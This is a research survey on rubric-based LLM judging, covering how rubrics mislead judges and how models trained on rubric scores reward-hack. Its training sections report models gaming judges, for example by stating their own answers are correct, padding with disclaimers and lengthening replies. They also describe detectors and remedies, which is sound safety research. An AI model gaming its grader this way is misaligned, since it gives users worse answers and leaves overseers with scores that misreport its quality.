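A judge can also answer every question correctly and still give a bad grade if the questions are wrong. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent inspects an invented company's cloud account and reports its security weaknesses. They planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew which reports were good. They then prepared 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed or made-up finding.

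*Testing General AI with Progressively Harder Open-Ended Instructions* uses six handwritten yes-or-no checks for each account and twelve more written by Claude Opus 5.5. The judge caught every flawed report with either list. It passed about 96% of the correct reports with the handwritten checks, but about 4% with the generated ones. Replacing the judge with either of two other Claude models changed these figures by only a few percentage points.

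The generated checks failed correct reports mostly for leaving out things the task never requested. One required the report to recommend turning off anonymous access, although the agent only had to list weaknesses. Each check looks reasonable on its own, but a report must pass all twelve, so even occasional wrong failures add up quickly.

The handwritten checks had an advantage because their author knew which weaknesses to expect. But a similar problem appeared in RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people had labeled each answer as faithful or unfaithful to its sources. Without a checklist, the judge passed 81% of the faithful answers and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten generated checks, it caught 95% of the unfaithful answers but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. Some of the checks forbade drawing inferences or merging passages, which an answer based on several sources can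 hardly avoid.

Dropping the checklist isn't safe either. Without one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report in the cloud test, but also every report with a missing finding, because nobody had asked it to look for omissions.

Testing a rubric mostly on flawed reports can hide its weaknesses. One generated draft rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 89% if 90% of the test reports are flawed, but 52%, about the same as a coin toss, if half are. Testers often build test collections by planting faults, so most of the reports in them are flawed.

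Asking a model to improve a rubric made the rubric worse. When Claude reviewed the handwritten checks for gaps and ambiguity, it added its own requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, it deleted a check for any other real weakness because the wording was "vague". That check had caught every report with an omission the rubric's author hadn't foreseen, and without it the rubric caught between 8% and 25% of them.

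### Criteria that go missing

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied the opposite fault. They had a language model write criteria for four legal tasks, such as a memo on whether a company should sign a contract with a supplier. Lawyers had already written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. One of these criteria required the summary to state the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

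The model generated a large pool of criteria that covered 87.6% of the lawyers' list. The pool was too large for a grader to use, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the criteria automatically and kept the top 60. These covered only 34.9% of the lawyers' list. A different 60 from the same pool would have covered the full 87.6%, but choosing them required seeing the lawyers' list first.

The ranking favored criteria that resembled many others in the pool. This tends to put several wordings of the same common concern near the top and an important criterion that appears only once near the bottom. Other ranking methods may do better, and the results cover only four tasks, with a model deciding which criteria matched. Still, the experiment shows that a long, sensible list can leave out most of what an expert would check, and an answer with the same omissions will pass.

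### Verdicts that the rubric predicts

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without seeing any answers. On medical questions, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer criteria and those with words like "fail" or "not" were more likely to get a "no" verdict.

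This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet and a good human grader would also say no to them more often. Anyone who has read Vasileva's results, for example, could predict that a model will probably fail to make every word different.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore also had a model write two answers to the same question, one that met a criterion and one that broke it. The judge assessed both answers correctly in only 38% of 493 pairs. When they instead reversed the criterion's meaning and kept the answer the same, the verdict changed as it should in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. These results are better evidence that the judge's verdicts depend too little on the text it is given. But a small model wrote the contrasting answers and reversed criteria. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5 7B from 2024,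 and leading judges may do much better.

### When the criteria conflict

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rubric may not determine a winner. In its example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer mentions walking and the bus, with the costs, and the other recommends one option in a few words. The rubric rewards naming two options, mentioning the cost, choosing one option and using at most 12 words, so each answer meets two of the four criteria. The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria carry 70% of the weight, and the shorter answer wins by the same margin if the last two do.

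Pan and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a rubric doesn't decide which answer is better. They told six small and medium-sized open models which answer was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to read any answers. A judge could declare a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise it had to say that the rubric didn't decide. They also told the judges not to pick a winner by counting how many criteria each answer won.

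The judges got every clear case right. In the 1,345 conflicts, however, they declared a winner from 9% (Mistral Small 24B) to 81% (GLM-4 9B) of the time. Some of these choices changed when Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. All 577 that stayed the same matched the banned rule of picking the answer with more criteria on its side.

Those six judges ran without reasoning. In a similar test, three models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Following a stated rule is therefore mostly a solved problem, but many rubrics don't include one. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the actual answers and no rule for conflicts, it declared a winner in 44% of 400 cases. In 30% of the cases, it did so without saying what it had assumed about the criteria's importance.

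A judge may be right to declare a winner, since a user who asks which answer is better usually wants a choice. But two judges can make different assumptions, and nobody can tell from their verdicts. A written formula makes the assumption visible. The requirement pass rate, for example, counts every criterion equally, so the two answers about the campus would tie.

A judge that matches the average rater perfectly will still often disagree with an individual user. Pan and colleagues used data in which four people compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also chose an overall winner. They tested the rule that a person prefers an answer that is ahead on at least one quality and behind on none. The rule was wrong in 0.6% of cases when it used the person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three people's ratings.

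### Agreement, validity and robustness

Agreement between judges is therefore a poor guarantee of a good rubric. Asgari and colleagues' three judges agreed closely while failing nearly every correct report. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measuring instrument and tests separately whether its criteria are well written, whether different judges reach the same verdicts, whether those verdicts match people's preferences, and whether an answer can score highly while missing the point of a criterion.

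They give the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply. A shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a laptop, but the shop's policy allows only 30 for electronics. A judge with only that rubric may give the fluent but wrong reply a high score, and several judges may agree perfectly on that score.

Roy and colleagues compared six ways of producing rubrics that apply to many prompts, and none was best at everything. AgentEval's criteria produced the most agreement between judges. Auto-Rubric's criteria were the best at predicting which of two answers people preferred, with 68.7% accuracy, and were the hardest to exploit.

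Agreement and resistance to exploitation can also change separately. Roy and colleagues rewrote some of their criteria, for instance by adding a clause about what not to reward. The share of exploitative answers that got high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement hardly changed (0.531 to 0.519 on a scale similar to kappa). So even a repaired rubric often rewards surface compliance.

### Several judges, programs and rankings

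Xu and colleagues average the scores of three judges, which evens out their differences in leniency. Asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote has a smaller and less reliable effect. In Wen and colleagues' test, five votes raised GLM-4.6's agreement with the human ranking from 0.422 to 0.484, but raised Qwen3 32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296.

Extra judges help only if their mistakes differ. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a rubric-grading study of the most confident errors made by a grading model called Jev. In those cases, about 96% of the verdicts from language models repeated the same wrong answer. Adding judges also can't correct a bad criterion.

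Checking simple requirements with a program avoids disagreement between judges. In COMPLEXIF, though, programs could check only about a fifth of the rubric items, and the rest included most of what makes an answer useful.

Xu and colleagues also recommend paying more attention to rankings than to scores. This works well for someone choosing between models, if the same judges grade all of them and the gaps aren't tiny. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the best model is good enough. A hospital choosing an assistant to write discharge notes would want to know how often the notes are wrong, so the difference between 68% and 61% would matter. A ranking can also be stable because every judge shares the same bias.

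None of these measures fixes a faulty rubric. For that, Asgari and colleagues suggest running the rubric on answers already known to be good or bad, and reporting the share of good answers that pass and the share of bad ones that fail. They also calculate how much each check contributes. If an answer fails *m* checks, each check gets 1/*m* of the credit if the answer was bad, or 1/*m* of the blame if it was good. Claude deleted 186 checks when reviewing rubrics. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch some bad answer, and just 2 had failed any good answer.

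A tester can use these figures to reject harmful edits. Asgari and colleagues combined them with a ban on removing checks learned from human labels, and 9 of 10 rubrics that would otherwise have got worse stayed within 5 points of their original quality. A more lenient passing rule can also help. Allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%, whereas three rounds of rewording by a model had left it at 5.6%. However, an answer with a single serious fault may now pass too, such as a dinner plan with no meal for a vegetarian guest.

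## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

Developers use rubrics and model judges to train models as well as to test them. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, often 8 or 16, and a judge scores each one against the rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest. After a few hundred rounds, the model mostly writes the kind of answer this judge scores highly.

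A judge can be accurate enough for testing but not for training. Suppose it wrongly accepts any dinner plan that contains the sentence "This menu is suitable for vegetarians", regardless of the menu. Few plans contain that sentence, so the mistake barely affects a test. In training, one plan in a group of 16 might include it by chance and outscore the rest, which makes the sentence more common in the next round. Eventually nearly every plan contains it, and the judge's once-rare mistake becomes common. Raising the score a system is trained on while moving away from what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

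*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise raises some scores and lowers others at random, so it mostly averages out. Bias depends on something the model can change, such as the length of its answer, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias alone.

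*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in training and concluded that how often a grader is wrong matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one study, reversing the verdicts on 40% of math questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a different study, the grader wrongly accepted arithmetic answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

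A model in *OPD Before RL* (2026) learned something very close to the vegetarian trick when it began stating in its answers to science questions that they were correct or met the requirements. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such statements, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This model had first been trained to imitate answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. A model prepared by a different method made such statements in only 1.7% of its answers, and its score barely changed under the new instruction.

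### How easy criteria outweigh an essential one

Reward hacking doesn't require a mistaken judge, because the formula that combines the verdicts can also cause it. Let *g* be 1 if the judge finds that a criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid, such as recommending a wrong dose. The usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

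Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. The essential criterion, with a weight of 4, is that the answer makes clear when to get emergency care. Six easy criteria, such as mentioning fluids and light clothing, have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets only the six easy criteria scores 6/10, or 0.6. An answer that meets the essential criterion and one easy one scores (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5. If these are the only two answers in the group, training makes the worse one more likely, even though the judge got every verdict right.

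The essential criterion would need a weight above 5 to reverse this order. But no fixed weight would work for every rubric, because a long enough list of easy criteria would outweigh it.

### Weak and strong training judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the damage done by mistaken judges from that done by incomplete rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric.

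The training was run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS 120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores weren't used in training. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject:

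$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *N* is 1 if the training judge newly credits a criterion, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the training judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
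| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medicine | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Science | 92.1% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, the panel rejected most of the gains that the weak judge had credited. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed a similar rise, so the original model's small size doesn't explain it.

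The rate might rise somewhat even if the model learned no new tricks, because chance mistakes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. Scores on HealthBench are firmer evidence that the model itself got worse. This test has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

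The weak judge's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have kept training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

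### Three ways a judge gives credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to explain 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three types. One criterion in their rubrics requires an answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how a judge could wrongly credit it.

| Type of failure | Share | An answer that gets credit wrongly |
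|---|---|---|
| The answer meets part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| The judge credits unstated content | 34.6% | says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers the reason |
| The judge matches the topic, not the claim | 29.4% | says that a woman's blood changes during pregnancy |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each type, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. Rubric writers can reduce the most common type by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, as InFoBench does.

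### Higher scores and worse answers

The model trained on medical questions with the strong judge beat the original model on 85.8% of questions when the panel of three judges compared their answers using the rubric. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table includes the same comparison on HealthBench questions.

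| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, at least partly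 because they made more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these correlations don't prove the cause.

However, the judges without a rubric were not neutral about length, because their instructions told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. This probably widened the gap in overall ratings, but it can't easily explain why factual correctness fell.

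Overall quality still falls less when the model is trained with a strong judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because doing so always earns credit for the criterion "well organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a method that makes such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

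Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If the trainer drops half the criteria at random, both keep a lead of 2 on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. If *f* is the share of criteria dropped and *dₖ* is an answer's lead on criterion *k*, the variance of its total lead is

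$$f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

which is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from answers that rely on one criterion. Yang and colleagues regard this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

GPT-4o mini judged Qwen3 8B's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hardest part of HealthBench, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. The highest scores during training hardly changed, and the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used. The method therefore mainly limits the damage from training too long, and a developer who stopped at the peak would gain little from it.

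Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which improved the results further at every model size.

### Scoring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) blames the weighted sum itself. In one of its examples, a model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in a long text.

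Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever example, the essential criterion might share a group with three easy ones, with a total weight of 7, while the other three form a second group. An answer that misses the essential criterion can then score at most 0.3. But the answer that met the essential criterion and one easy one now scores 0, because it completes neither group. Strict grouping thus gives a model less credit for partial improvement.

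The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for that user, scored on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
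| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made little difference, but judging the criteria together recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each item separately, and probably not from the strict rule. All the trained versions still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the total.

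### Evidence, balance and unnecessary sentences

Three remedies from October 2026 change what earns credit within a rubric. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from a case in which a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived, but the judge gave it credit for saying only that guidelines differ between regions.

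To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. A rubric score from such a judge is weak evidence that an answer contains the required content.

MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the credit:

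$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

An answer without the required content should then score low, however well it is written. The method also rewords unclear criteria during training and has a second, smaller model answer factual questions using only the trained model's answer. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with the same training under a fixed judge. Gains on the hardest part of HealthBench were about 3 points.

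The evidence check accounts for only part of this. Removing it lowered the HealthBench score by 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat requests into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising during training while scores for conciseness steadily fell, because a few heavily weighted dimensions dominated the total.

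For each dimension, their remedy subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score and divides by the spread, then weights all dimensions equally. This raised the average score late in training on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 69.5 for the better version of Rubric Dropout. On HealthBench the two methods were nearly equal, perhaps because the medical rubrics were already better balanced. Averaging the dimensions without adjusting for spread did worse than the original sum.

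Balancing can't restore a quality missing from the rubric. Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward model trained on human preferences and counted only the part of its score that the rubric couldn't predict. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 79.6. Training with the reward model alone reached 77.1, well above any version that used only the rubric, though Arena-Hard may favor this kind of training because it compares whole answers.

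Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address padding and false claims directly. Their reward, FORK, splits an answer into sentences and calculates its precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. It combines precision *P* with rubric coverage *C*. When both count equally, the formula is

$$F = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

An answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.32, while one with 60% of each scores 0.60. After ordinary rubric training, the medical model beat its original version in only 10.6% of comparisons made without a rubric, the same reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. With FORK, it won 68.0%. On HealthBench, its win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

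These are large gains, but FORK treats a sentence as necessary only if it helps meet a rubric criterion. It would therefore count the suggestion of a birthday cake as padding, even if the host liked the idea.

### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's gaps before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write, for each rubric, an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. One such answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the original rubric didn't check for.

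If a second judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still there. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement didn't come from longer lists.

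It was important for the attacker to write an actual bad answer. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%. This fits Asgari and colleagues' finding that a model asked to improve a rubric can easily make it worse. They also recommend checking that a known good answer still passes, but neither condition for accepting a revision requires this. The quality judge can also be wrong about a fault and so introduce a bad criterion. Since the attacks happen before training, they may miss tricks that a model discovers only after thousands of attempts.

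### Benchmarks that resemble the training rubric

A rubric benchmark may not reveal any of this damage if its criteria resemble the ones used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge scored the same kind of model on HealthBench with two sets of criteria, and found a gain with one and a large loss with the other. The gain was in coverage, the usual HealthBench score, so a developer who reported only that score would have announced an improvement.

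The training rubrics in that experiment didn't come from HealthBench, and neither did those used by Mahmoud and colleagues. In their work, training with the strong judge raised the HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.31, yet judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the 718 HealthBench questions without a tie. Apparently this can happen even when the training and test rubrics differ, as long as both mainly reward including content.

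Some researchers both train and test on HealthBench. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses 2,000 of its conversations for training and 2,500 for testing. Fan and Yoon train on the easier conversations and test on the hardest. Keeping the conversations separate prevents a model from memorizing answers, but the model can still learn what HealthBench's criteria tend to reward. Instruction-following tests raise the same concern, since Surge AI, which built ComplexConstraints, also produces similar prompts for training.

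A higher score on such a test shows that the model meets more criteria of that kind, but developers need different evidence to show that its answers are better. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that its method also did best on CSEDB, a medical benchmark with different sources, tasks and rubrics. PubMedQA is a stronger check because it has definite answers. Side-by-side comparisons with the original model also help if the judge considers false claims and unnecessary text as well as content.

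### When the reference judges may be wrong

Most of the evidence that training made answers worse comes from other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. So when the judge and the panel disagreed, the panel wasn't clearly right, and some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong judge may be errors by the panel. The weak judge agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence against it is stronger.

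The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to get high scores from any of these judges. It is unknown how well the panel matches experts on answers from a model that has been trained this way.

Requiring all three judges to agree protects less than it seems to. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

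Judges can also disagree completely about which model is better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared trained and untrained models without using a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

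Both judges rated the medical model worse and the writing model much better after rubric training, so the training isn't always harmful. They disagreed about the science model, so a study with only one of these judges could have confidently concluded either that the training helped or that it hurt, depending on the judge.

Yang and colleagues, who introduced Rubric Dropout, argue that a falling score is more convincing than a large gap between judges. A reference judge that is always too harsh by the same amount would lower every score, but it wouldn't make scores rise and then fall during training. This is a good argument against a constant bias, but it doesn't rule out a judge that makes more mistakes as answers get longer, for example by overlooking advice in the middle of a 10,000-character reply. Physicians could settle much of the medical question by comparing answers from the original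 and trained models without knowing which was which.

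## Whether a passing answer shows understanding

Suppose the grading is perfect and the assistant's dinner plan feeds six people, one of them vegetarian, for under $60. The assistant may have worked out what the host needed, or it may have adapted a plan from a very similar request in its training data. The host can't tell which from one good answer. The host can learn more by rewording the request as "half a dozen people, one of whom doesn't eat meat", changing the number of guests to seven, or asking in the middle of a conversation about something else.

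In a test, understanding an instruction can mean still doing what was asked when the wording, details or setting change but the purpose doesn't. Some of these changes should alter the plan, since a meal for seven guests needs seven portions, but others should not. This definition refers only to behavior, and some philosophers argue that no behavior could ever be enough to show understanding.

### Can behavior settle the question?

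In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite, so programmers write down every one in which one side's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

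Block describes a machine that answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that a thinking machine could work differently from a human brain, just as Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing behavior rule out intelligence.

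In John Searle's "Chinese room", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for Chinese symbols and passes out fluent answers without understanding them. If Searle is right that following rules for symbols isn't enough for meaning, no test score can show that a language model understands, since the room would get full marks too. Bender and Koller's octopus argument, unlike Searle's, predicts a failure that a tester can look for. An octopus listens in on a cable between two stranded islanders and imitates one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear.

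The best answer to Block comes from physics. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could keep up. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information per word, talk carries β ≈ 17 bits per second, so there are about 2 to the power βt different conversations lasting *t* seconds. A store of radius *r* can hold αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them. The longest conversation it can cover is therefore

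$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

Each extra second of the test multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000. Shieber assumed that the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and that its storage could fill a space as large as a signal could cross during the test. The machine would still run out of storage after 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimeter and a radius of one mile, it would run out in less than six seconds.

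Block could reply that his point was about the concept of intelligence, so his machine needs to be possible only in principle. But Shieber's result still means that any real system that gets through a long, unpredictable conversation must be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

Shieber's argument doesn't protect a fixed test. IFEval's prompts are public, and a file with one good answer to each would take up a megabyte or two, so anyone could build Block's machine for IFEval in an afternoon. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes a subtler shortcut. A system that can't judge the tone of a film review could do well on a set of reviews by finding each film's title and looking up its average rating. Small edits that turn a favorable review into an unfavorable one would expose the shortcut.

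A tester has a practical reason to care about the difference. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that people developed the concept because they can observe only a small part of anyone's performance, usually under routine conditions, and need some other sign of whom to trust. On this view, we use understanding to predict competence in situations we haven't seen, though the two aren't the same. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "functional understanding in bounded domains" but not with the kind that comes with human experience. Tests can measure the functional kind, but they don't help answer Searle's question.

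### Ten versions of each request

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to instruction following. Its benchmark, IFEval++, expands each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten, containing the original and three variants of each kind below.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | a blog post on sleeping well, at least 400 words |
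| Rephrased | the same request in other words |
| Harmless requirement added | at least 400 words, with one blank line between paragraphs |
| Detail changed | around 450 words |

If a requirement has no number to change, such as answering in JSON, the third kind of variant changes the task instead. A language model wrote the variants, and a second model that could see the grading code checked them for flaws. In a trial, the second model caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed cases.

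A group's score, reliable@k, is 1 if the answers to all *k* prompts pass and 0 otherwise. This is the same rule as the task pass rate, applied to prompts instead of requirements. The benchmark reports the average reliable@10 across all groups. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open.

| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
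| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5's score fell the least, and the score of Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, fell the most. In about 95 of the 541 groups, GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one variant. The ranking also changed, with Gemma 3 27B placing 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

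Some drop in the score is inevitable when ten answers have to pass instead of one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It actually passed all ten 78.4% of the time, because its failures tend to occur in the same groups of prompts. The drop is therefore a fair measure of how often a user who rewords a request will hit a failure, but it doesn't prove that the variants confused the model.

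Some variants also change the difficulty. For example, "around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400". GPT-5 passed the original and all three variants in 90.4% of groups with rephrasings, 88.7% with changed details and 86.5% with added requirements, so groups that changed only the wording failed least often.

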